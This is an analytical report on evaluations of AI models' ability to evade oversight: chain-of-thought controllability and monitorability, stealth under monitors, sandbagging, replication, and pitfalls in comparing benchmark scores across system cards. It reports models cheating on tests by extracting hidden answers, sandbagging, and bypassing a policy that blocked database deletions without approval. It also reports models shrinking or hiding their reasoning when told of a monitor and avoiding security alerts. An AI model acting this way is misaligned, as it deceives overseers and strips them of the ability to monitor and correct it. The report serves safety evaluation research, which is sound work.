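The main test of how well models can control their visible reasoning is CoT-Control, which Chen, McCarthy and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026). The test pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a particular word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

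In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported results that looked reassuring, with 13 models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their reasoning as instructed. Models often detected that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them about a monitor raised their scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but much less on new ones.

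GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but control rose with GPT-5.6 Sol and again with GPT-6 Astra. The table combines figures from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The Astra card also contains the UK institute's results.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Control, about 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
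| CoT-Control, 750–1,250 tokens of reasoning | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK institute's controllability test | – | – | 48% | 93% |

OpenAI groups the scores by length because a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to break the instruction. If a model had a 95% chance of obeying an instruction through each 100 tokens, it would comply throughout 60% of 1,000-token chains but only 8% of 5,000-token ones. A model that wrote less would therefore get a higher average score. Astra writes less than Sol, but comparing them at matched lengths removes most of that advantage. This comparison might even understate the change, because a problem that takes Astra 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one that takes Sol 1,000, and models have less control on harder problems.

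The choice of chain-of-thought length also affects how early a warning appears. Sol's score of 1.3% looked negligible when OpenAI published it, but it was about three times GPT-5.5's, and on shorter chains of thought it was more than nine times as high. The two rows use somewhat different sets of problems, but they suggest that the rise had begun before Astra.

Obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI acknowledges that CoT-Control could overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. Some of its instructions also test how well a model can answer without reasoning in writing. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and then answered correctly, which it could do only because it didn't need to reason about the question in writing.

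Anthropic's less detailed results support the same conclusion. The company described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking.

### Monitorability

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models received high ratings for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say it can't replace tests of models trying to evade a monitor.

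OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model does a task, then a monitor answers a question about the model's behavior, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score, g-mean², is the share of runs with the behavior that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that caught 80% of cheating and cleared 90% of honest runs would score 0.72, and one that flagged every run would score zero.

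On these tests, monitorability was steady at first and then fell. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, describes its monitorability as mostly similar to that of earlier models, and OpenAI found Sol similar to GPT-5.5 on average. Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made destructive actions easier to detect, but it was harder to tell from its reasoning when it was going to present unverified work as finished.

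Astra then scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned for longer, but one exception was a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning presented the conclusion as independent. Comparing the models only at equal length would understate the practical change, because Astra reasons more briefly than Sol at the same effort setting.

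A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests this was because Astra acknowledged more openly what had influenced its answers. In one covert task, however, Astra intended to hide its action as much as Sol did but was worse at it. A higher monitorability score can therefore reflect a model's lack of skill at hiding its actions, which may not last. When the monitor had access to everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

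Claude models show no steady decline on a related measure. When the UK institute tested whether models sabotage safety research, it counted how often their reasoning and output disagreed. Anthropic reported rates of 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5, which was released a month later. The rates for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were between 2.7% and 5.4%.

A model's reasoning can agree with its output and still be incomplete. In one of Anthropic's examples, a policy blocked Opus 5 from deleting rows in a database. The model wrote that it could use a workaround or hand the job back to the user, then used the workaround. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it believed the user had already approved. The user had not, and the model's written reasoning didn't mention any approval.

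Monitoring also depends on who can see the reasoning. When the UK institute tested Astra through the interface available to users, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An outside monitor would have had little to read, even if the model reasoned openly.

### Astra and Sol under adversarial testing

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the evidence of Astra's reduced monitorability comes from adversarial tests, which push the model to evade monitors. Its monitorability also fell on the standard tests, but the adversarial results are more striking.

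In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, because Astra rarely did so unprompted. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning.

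This is a small piece of evidence about propensity as well as capability, since nobody had asked for concealment. But OpenAI had ordered the attack, and Astra may have inferred that staying unnoticed was part of the task. The effect also wasn't general, since merely mentioning the monitor made no clear difference in a sandbagging test. In that test, explicitly telling Astra to evade the monitor cut the share of sandbagged answers it caught to below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

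Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better. They caught every successful attack on the decoy server, and Astra never evaded them in a sandbox-escape test. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of its own services, a sensitive monitor that saw the full record missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production monitoring was less reliable, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team.

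Losing the ability to monitor a model's reasoning matters most when its actions reveal little. Deleting a safeguard is suspicious regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. But a wrong answer on a capability test looks the same whether the model was unable to answer correctly or deliberately underperformed, and the chain of thought may be the only evidence of which happened.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. The number of such tasks grows as models improve. For example, if Sol could do 10% of a set of harmful tasks without written reasoning and Astra could do 40%, Astra could do four times as many without exposing a plan, even if neither model could hide the reasoning it needed to write down.

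Controllability could also make the monitorability scores less trustworthy. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Sol's results barely changed under the same prompt. Astra couldn't make itself more monitorable on request, so it probably couldn't inflate its score. But a model that can lower its monitorability could reason openly during a test and reveal less afterwards.

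### Hidden and visible reasoning in Claude models

Anthropic's stealth tests offer another way to estimate how much protection visible reasoning gives. The estimate is the agent's stealth success rate when the monitor can read its reasoning, divided by its rate when it reasons in a hidden scratchpad. A lower ratio means visible reasoning gives more protection.

For Opus 4.6, the share was 39%, based on figures in its own card (18% divided by 46%). For Mythos Preview, it was about a third, using the hidden-scratchpad rate of 13.8% from *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on that model's card. It was near zero for Mythos 5 and about two-thirds for Mythos 5.1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reading the reasoning stopped almost all of Mythos 5's covert successes but only about a third of Mythos 5.1's.

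Much of that apparent change came from differences in the tests. When Anthropic retested the unchanged Mythos Preview alongside Mythos 5.1, with a newer monitor and instructions chosen to maximise stealth, the older model's share rose from about a third to a little under two-thirds. The better instructions had probably made it less likely to reveal the side task in its reasoning.

Comparisons within one card are more informative. *Covert Capabilities*, notes from the same outside source, reports that Mythos Preview and the older Claude models did about equally well when their scratchpad was hidden. Mythos Preview's lead when its reasoning was visible therefore came from revealing less in that reasoning. Mythos 5 lost this advantage.

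### General ability, training or design

General ability explains some of the rise in controllability. In two families of open-weight models, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. But control fell slightly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model released with Sol, scored about as low on controllability as earlier models, although OpenAI reported that it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on a test of professional medical work. If general ability were the main cause of the rise, Terra should have scored higher than they did.

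Training is a stronger candidate, but its effect has differed between models. In an open-weight model called OLMo, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. In Astra it rose, which OpenAI had not seen in its previous models. The most obvious cause would be a reward that depended on the chain of thought, which would teach a model to write what the grader liked, but OpenAI was fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct pressure of this kind. Anthropic also said that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought for Opus 4.5. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, since rewarding quick solutions, for example, could teach a model to write less without anyone grading what it wrote.

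A change in architecture could also affect a model's control over its visible reasoning, because a model that did more internal computation per token would need to write less. OpenAI was quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not explain its greater control, but outsiders can't check this without comparable models built on the old and new architectures.

The most useful clue may be OpenAI's finding that controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. A model that doesn't need its chain of thought to solve a problem can fill it with whatever the instructions ask for, so Astra could have gained control without any training in concealment. If this explanation is right, control should drop sharply on problems the model can't solve without written reasoning, even when the chain of thought is short. If control stays high on those problems, the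 model has learned to shape reasoning it needs, which would be more worrying.

Developers could separate the other causes by training copies of one model from the same starting point and changing one element of the training, such as a penalty for long reasoning. Training two different architectures in the same way would isolate the effect of architecture. OpenAI is investigating whether future training runs can reverse the increase. If they can do so without making the model less capable, general ability will be a poor explanation for the increase.

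## How much these series add to general capability

New models usually do better than old ones at almost everything, so a higher score on a test of evading human control may only reflect greater general ability. These tests add information when a model scores well above or below what a general measure of ability would predict.

### Two measures of general ability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of a task. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

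GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

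The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on more than one. A model gets a higher index score by doing well on harder benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-mini.

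Changing a benchmark can change the results for models already tested. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Both measures also favour work that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on the two measures greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can complete. "General ability" here therefore means ability across many well-defined tasks.

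### Testing for added information

Researchers can test for added information with a regression, which fits a line through the results of several models and predicts each model's control-relevant score from its general ability:

predicted score = *a* + *b* × general index

residual = observed score − predicted score

The residual is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. Suppose four models score 140, 145, 150 and 155 on the index, and 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% on a stealth test. A line fitted to these scores rises by 0.4 percentage points per index point, so it predicts 10% for a fifth model at 160. If that model scores 3%, its residual is −7 percentage points, and anyone relying on the index would have overestimated its ability to act covertly.

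The time horizon grows by doubling, so its logarithm works better in this formula than its raw value. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a curve fits better than a straight line near those limits.

A residual may be only measurement error. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 an interval of 158.0 to 167.3 on its own version of the index. With the slope in the example, the predicted stealth score differs by almost 4 points between the two ends of that interval. A second test of the same ability is a good check, because chance would seldom produce a large residual in the same direction twice, though an error in the index could still affect both tests.

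Comparing scores with the index, rather than charting them by date, also avoids mistaking faster general progress for a new and separate danger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have gained on the company's index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A control-relevant score that followed the index exactly would also have started rising nearly twice as fast, but its residuals would be zero.

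The size of that acceleration is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real gains. Outsiders can't examine all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

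### What studies of benchmarks have found

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. That sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

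Many of the rankings matched closely. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was no more distinct from general capability than they were. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct, so a test's subject is a poor guide to whether it adds information.

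They worried that developers could present gains in general ability as progress on safety. The corresponding mistake with tests of evading control is to count one gain in general ability as several new signs of danger. The study can't show how large that mistake would be today, because it used models from 2024 or earlier and did not cover stealth or replication.

Later work on ordinary benchmarks found a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general component explained about half of the variation in scores. A second, borderline significant component distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component were all Claude models, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

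Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability might drive all the scores, or developers might train many separate skills at once because customers want them all. The second component is weak evidence for separate skills. Customers don't ask for covert action, so stealth could lag far behind the index if skills mostly need their own training. But if one ability drives all the scores, models should get better at hiding their actions without any training for it.

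### Why agreement between tests adds little evidence

If replication scores have closely followed the index of general ability, a developer can use a forecast of the index to predict future replication scores and prepare safeguards before it has a model to test.

The same correlation makes rising scores on several tests weaker evidence of growing risk than they appear. Suppose scores rise on five tests, and each rise is twice as likely when risk is growing as when it isn't. If the rises were independent, all five together would be 32 times as likely (2⁵), but if a single gain in general ability caused them all, they would be only about twice as likely.

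Real tests fall between these extremes. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If five tests all had that correlation with one another, their average would vary as much as the average of about 1.3 independent tests:

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.73) ≈ 1.3

Correlations can also be high just because the models come from different periods. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Comparing models released close together gives better evidence, as does checking whether the models that gained most on the index also gained most on the control-relevant test.

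Few models are available for such comparisons. If six models show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.98. With 26 models, as in the 2024 study, it would run from about 0.6 to 0.9. Even comparisons between general measures have this problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, notes on the research behind the ECI, chrisg777 observes that no single benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's time horizon data.

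### Opus 5 and the two Mythos models

Claude Opus 5 seems clearly worse at stealth than its general ability would suggest. It is about as capable as Mythos 5, yet its stealth success rate is far below that of Mythos Preview. However, the ability and stealth comparisons use different Mythos models.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can be compared fairly well on general ability. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 and Mythos 5 at 161.3 on its version of the index, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. Results on AI research tasks were mixed. Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speedup on a hard model-training task, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5, but passed 81% of the complex tests on a compiler task, compared with 85%. Anthropic ran these tasks on an earlier version of Opus 5 that it considered representative.

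This pair provides little evidence about stealth, however, because both models had low rates on SHADE-Arena when the monitor could read their reasoning, as the index would predict for two models of similar ability. The small gap between their rates means little because the rates come from different system cards.

Opus 5 and Mythos Preview offer a clean comparison on stealth because Anthropic tested both on the same tasks for the same system card. Opus 5 had the highest index score Anthropic had measured, although not by a meaningful margin, so there is no sign that Mythos Preview was more capable overall. If stealth simply rose with the index, Opus 5 should have been at least as stealthy, but Mythos Preview did better. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos Preview had also outscored Mythos 5 under matched conditions and stood out on both LinuxArena and SHADE-Arena.

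Mythos Preview is unusual among these models because it was much better at avoiding detection than its general ability would suggest. Opus 5 scored moderately higher on SHADE-Arena than earlier Opus models, as expected from its greater general ability.

### Training, refusal and gaps in the index

Training for a particular skill can make two equally capable models differ on it. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5, although Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity. General capability gains evidently explain much of the improvement over Opus 4.8. The remaining difference from Mythos 5 could come from training on this skill, or from a strength that the index doesn't capture.

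A small experiment in the same card gives some support to the second explanation. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. There were only three runs, but they may be relevant because SHADE-Arena also consists of long tasks. If a model handles long tasks worse than its index score suggests, it could get a low stealth score without being bad at concealment.

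Safety training could also lower the score. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's behavioural tests, so it may have refused some of SHADE-Arena's harmful side tasks. Refusal and trouble with long jobs are weaker explanations for its low rate on LinuxArena, where it fell short on concealment.

Testers could separate unwillingness from inability by running a helpful-only version of Opus 5 on the same tasks. If that version matched Mythos Preview's stealth success rate, safety training would be the likely cause of the gap. Opus 5's low score would then be less reassuring, because the protection would disappear if someone removed the training.

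### Which abilities follow general ability

The table gives a provisional judgement for each ability, based on results from earlier tests. Most of the table uses release order as a stand-in for general ability, because few of these models have published scores on both a general index and a control-relevant test.

| Ability | Relation to general ability | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Follows it. Success rose or stayed level with each release in Palisade's test of the whole sequence. | Three Claude and three GPT models |
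| Recognising a test when asked | Mostly follows it, though Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than the equally capable Mythos 5. | Five Claude models |
| Covert action under monitoring | Departs from it. Mythos Preview outscored two later models that were at least as capable. | Six Claude models, not all under the same conditions |
| Control over visible reasoning | Departs from it. Control did not rise with every release, and GPT-5.6 Terra showed no clear gain over older models. | Five OpenAI models |
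| Sandbagging on research | Unclear. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7. | Two Claude models |

No row has more than six models, and four of the five rows cover a single developer. These results still show that a general capability index can badly mispredict a model's stealth and control over its reasoning, so developers need to test each new model for both. But the data are too limited to show that replication will keep following the index, particularly for a model that has to get past its developer's security.

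## Whether scores in different system cards can be compared

Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* explains that Opus 4.8 therefore inherited the older model's risk profile. METR reasoned similarly when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. Such decisions depend on a fair comparison between the two models, but tests with the same name often don't produce comparable scores.

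### What can change under the same test name

At least nine things can change between system cards even when a test keeps the same name. The table gives a documented example of each. The example for tools uses scores that R&D World (2026) compiled on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot (a version saved during training) | Anthropic tested the final version of Opus 5 unless it stated otherwise. For Sonnet 5's chemical and biological tests, Anthropic reported the highest score of any snapshot. |
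| Safeguards | A helpful-only version of Mythos Preview did slightly worse on SHADE-Arena than the released version. |
| Tools | Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trailed it by 0.2 with them. |
| Token budget | Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena was modest at low reasoning budgets and grew at higher ones. |
| Task subset | Repairs to the LinuxBench software slightly changed which tasks counted towards Opus 4.8's score. |
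| Monitor | For Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced a Sonnet 4 monitor with one based on Opus 4.6 that reasons before it scores a run. |
| Suspicion threshold | The monitor flagged about 1% of honest runs in the tests of Opus 4.5, and about 2% in an experiment on Mythos Preview. |
| Failed runs | SHADE-Arena results for Opus 4.8 leave out attempts that ended in an error. Mythos Preview's 69 successes in 200 LinuxBench tasks count a few tasks that never started. |
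| Averaging | Anthropic pooled all attempts for Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, Anthropic worked out a rate for each task and then averaged the rates. |

Some of these seemingly minor changes can have large effects. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one of 24 tasks and never on the rest. With 75 attempts at each task, pooling all the attempts and averaging the success rates of the tasks both give 4.2%. If errors then remove half the attempts at the task it can do, the pooled rate drops to 2.1%, while the average across tasks stays at 4.2%.

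The error bars also depend on the method. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's intervals measured only the variation between attempts on a fixed set of tasks. In the example without errors, this would give a simple interval of about 3% to 5%. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured the variation between tasks, which in the same example would give an interval of 0% to 12.5%. Anyone who compared the two sets of error bars would wrongly conclude that the older result was much more precise.

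A small change in the suspicion threshold can also change the score substantially. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of completed covert tasks when its threshold flags 1% of honest runs. If the suspicion scores of honest and covert runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 2% of honest runs would cut the misses to about 6%. The agent's stealth success rate would fall by about 40% with no change in the agent or the monitor.

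Reporting the highest score across a model's snapshots pushes the reported score up. If five snapshots have the same true ability, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Reporting the highest score is sensible caution in a safety test, but it exaggerates the growth in scores from an older model to a newer one if the developer tested fewer snapshots of the older model.

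Several parts of an evaluation can also change at once. In its sandbagging audits, Anthropic found transcripts worth a closer look in 20 of 1,000 cases (2%) for Mythos Preview, 9 of 2,440 (0.4%) for Mythos 5, and 18 of 850 (2.1%) for Opus 5. But Sonnet 4.6 graded the first set and Mythos Preview graded the second, and for Opus 5 Anthropic lowered the general strangeness score that triggered a review. These changes in the rate are therefore not evidence about sandbagging.

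Anthropic points out many of these changes. For example, it warned that results from its updated test of how models handle false premises were not comparable with earlier ones because it had made the questions much harder. But it described the SHADE-Arena set-up as "unchanged" for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, even though it calculated their averages and error bars differently. The same test can also appear under different names. Anthropic's cards called one test Minimal-LinuxBench until June 2026, and later cards call it LinuxArena.

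Comparisons within one card avoid most of these problems, but not all. In the Mythos 5 card, the hidden-scratchpad results come from runs at maximum reasoning effort for the two Mythos models and from runs without extended thinking for the others. The Mythos Preview card includes a test of whether models invent information when they lack a tool or document. Anthropic picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to do this, so Opus 4.6 looks worse on the test than an equally reliable model would.

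### How a new monitor can reverse a trend

Suppose an older model completes 40% of its hidden tasks and evades the monitor in 30% of those, for a stealth success rate of 12%. A newer model completes 60% and would evade the same monitor in 40% of those, for a rate of 24%. But the developer has installed a better monitor, which the newer model evades in only 10% of the tasks it completes, so its published rate is 6%.

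| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 12% (published) | Not tested |
| Newer model | 24% (not tested) | 6% (published) |

The published score falls by half, even though the newer model is twice as good at evading the old monitor. Both published scores are correct, and they suggest that the developer's current protection works better than its old one, which matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model. But a reader who mistook the drop for a loss of ability would expect the next model to be safe under any monitor.

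Anthropic upgraded the SHADE-Arena monitor between testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so their original scores can't be compared directly. Opus 4.6 scored 18% against the old monitor but between 0% and 3% against the new one. Mythos Preview scored 4–5% against the new monitor, so with the monitor held constant, the rate probably rose.

A strong monitor also makes models harder to tell apart. Sonnet 5 had a stealth success rate of zero on LinuxArena because the monitors flagged every side task it completed. A model slightly better or worse at hiding would also have scored zero. A monitor too weak for developers to rely on can therefore still be useful for tracking how well models hide.

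### Mythos Preview's unexplained SHADE-Arena score

Anthropic said Opus 5's stealth success rate of 4–5% was well below Mythos Preview's. But *SHADE-Arena*, a page of outside notes on the test, also gives a rate of about 4–5% for Mythos Preview.

The outside notes accurately report the 4–5% in Mythos Preview's own card, which comes from tests in which the monitor could read the model's reasoning. The Opus 5 card also refers to tests with visible reasoning, so confusion with the hidden-scratchpad results doesn't explain the difference. Mythos Preview must have scored considerably higher in the later comparison, which Anthropic showed only in a chart.

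Anthropic may have changed how it averaged the results. It gave every task equal weight in the Opus 5 card but did not explain how it had calculated the rate in the Mythos Preview card. If errors had removed many attempts at the tasks where Mythos Preview succeeded, a switch from pooling all attempts to weighting tasks equally could have doubled its rate. Anthropic may also have changed the monitor, since it did not name the one it used for SHADE-Arena in the Opus 5 card. A different snapshot of Mythos Preview could explain part of the difference, but not all of it. According to the outside notes, the snapshot that did best on these tests scored 5.4% with its ordinary instructions in a separate experiment.

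Mythos Preview's score seems to have already changed by June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote then that Mythos 5's improved rate of 9.2% did not clearly exceed Mythos Preview's ordinary rate. That would be odd if Mythos Preview were still at 4–5%, unless the error bars were very wide, which they could be with 24 tasks. Mythos Preview's hidden-scratchpad rate had also changed, from 13.8% to 15.5%.

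Anthropic hasn't published enough to resolve the discrepancy. Its ranking of the two models in the Opus 5 card is still the better evidence, because it tested them side by side. The two 4–5% figures don't show that the models are equally stealthy. Anthropic could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the numbers behind the chart, including the successes and valid attempts for each task.

### How analysis choices change a time horizon

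Even when the runs stay the same, a different analysis can change the score. METR's time horizon shows this well because METR publishes its code and data and has tested its own choices. METR models an agent's chance of success on a task as:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

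Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the estimated horizons of the strongest models, whose 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the set, because a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The mistake had therefore made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

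The correction left Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but other reasonable choices would have given quite different results. Using different curve shapes changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the drop was more likely due to Opus 4.6 doing very well on a handful of them.

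When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can't lower a model's score on any task. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply and reach 50% success at a shorter task length. A later model that stopped making careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore get a shorter horizon despite being better at everything.

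These alternatives mostly stay within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

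The treatment of cheating can matter far more than any of these choices. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

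| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 16 months of progress.

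None of the three rules gives a neutral measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. For example, a model that could solve half of the tasks but cheated on a random 30% of them would score 35%. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden answer key takes some skill. METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold can change how often a model cheats, so the same rule can affect two models differently.

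METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable for a decision about one model, but the judgement can't be used as another data point for the trend, because it is partly based on that trend.

### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Comparisons between developers are even harder, because the companies often report different quantities. The table gives examples of what each has published on the five abilities. A company may have tested an ability even where the table shows a dash.

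| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Results of experiments with open-weight models | Results of 100 trials on a stated set of tasks, for GPT-4o | – |
| Covert action under monitoring | Stealth success rates, some only in charts | Share of covert actions that a monitor caught, for Sol and Astra | How many of five challenges a model passed |
| Situational awareness | How often models mention a test, and readings of their internal activity | How often models mention a test, including results from Apollo Research | How many of eleven challenges a model passed |
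| Sandbagging | Number of suspicious transcripts in a sample | Share of deliberately bad answers that a monitor caught | – |
| Control over visible reasoning | Charts of how well models follow instructions about their reasoning | CoT-Control scores at stated lengths of reasoning | – |

The figures for covert action cannot be converted into one another without more information. OpenAI's share covers only covert actions that took place, while Anthropic's rate also counts attempts the agent failed to complete. If a monitor catches 90% of completed covert tasks, an agent that completes 30% of the tasks it attempts has a stealth success rate of 3%, and one that completes 80% has a rate of 8%. Google's pass counts do not give a rate.

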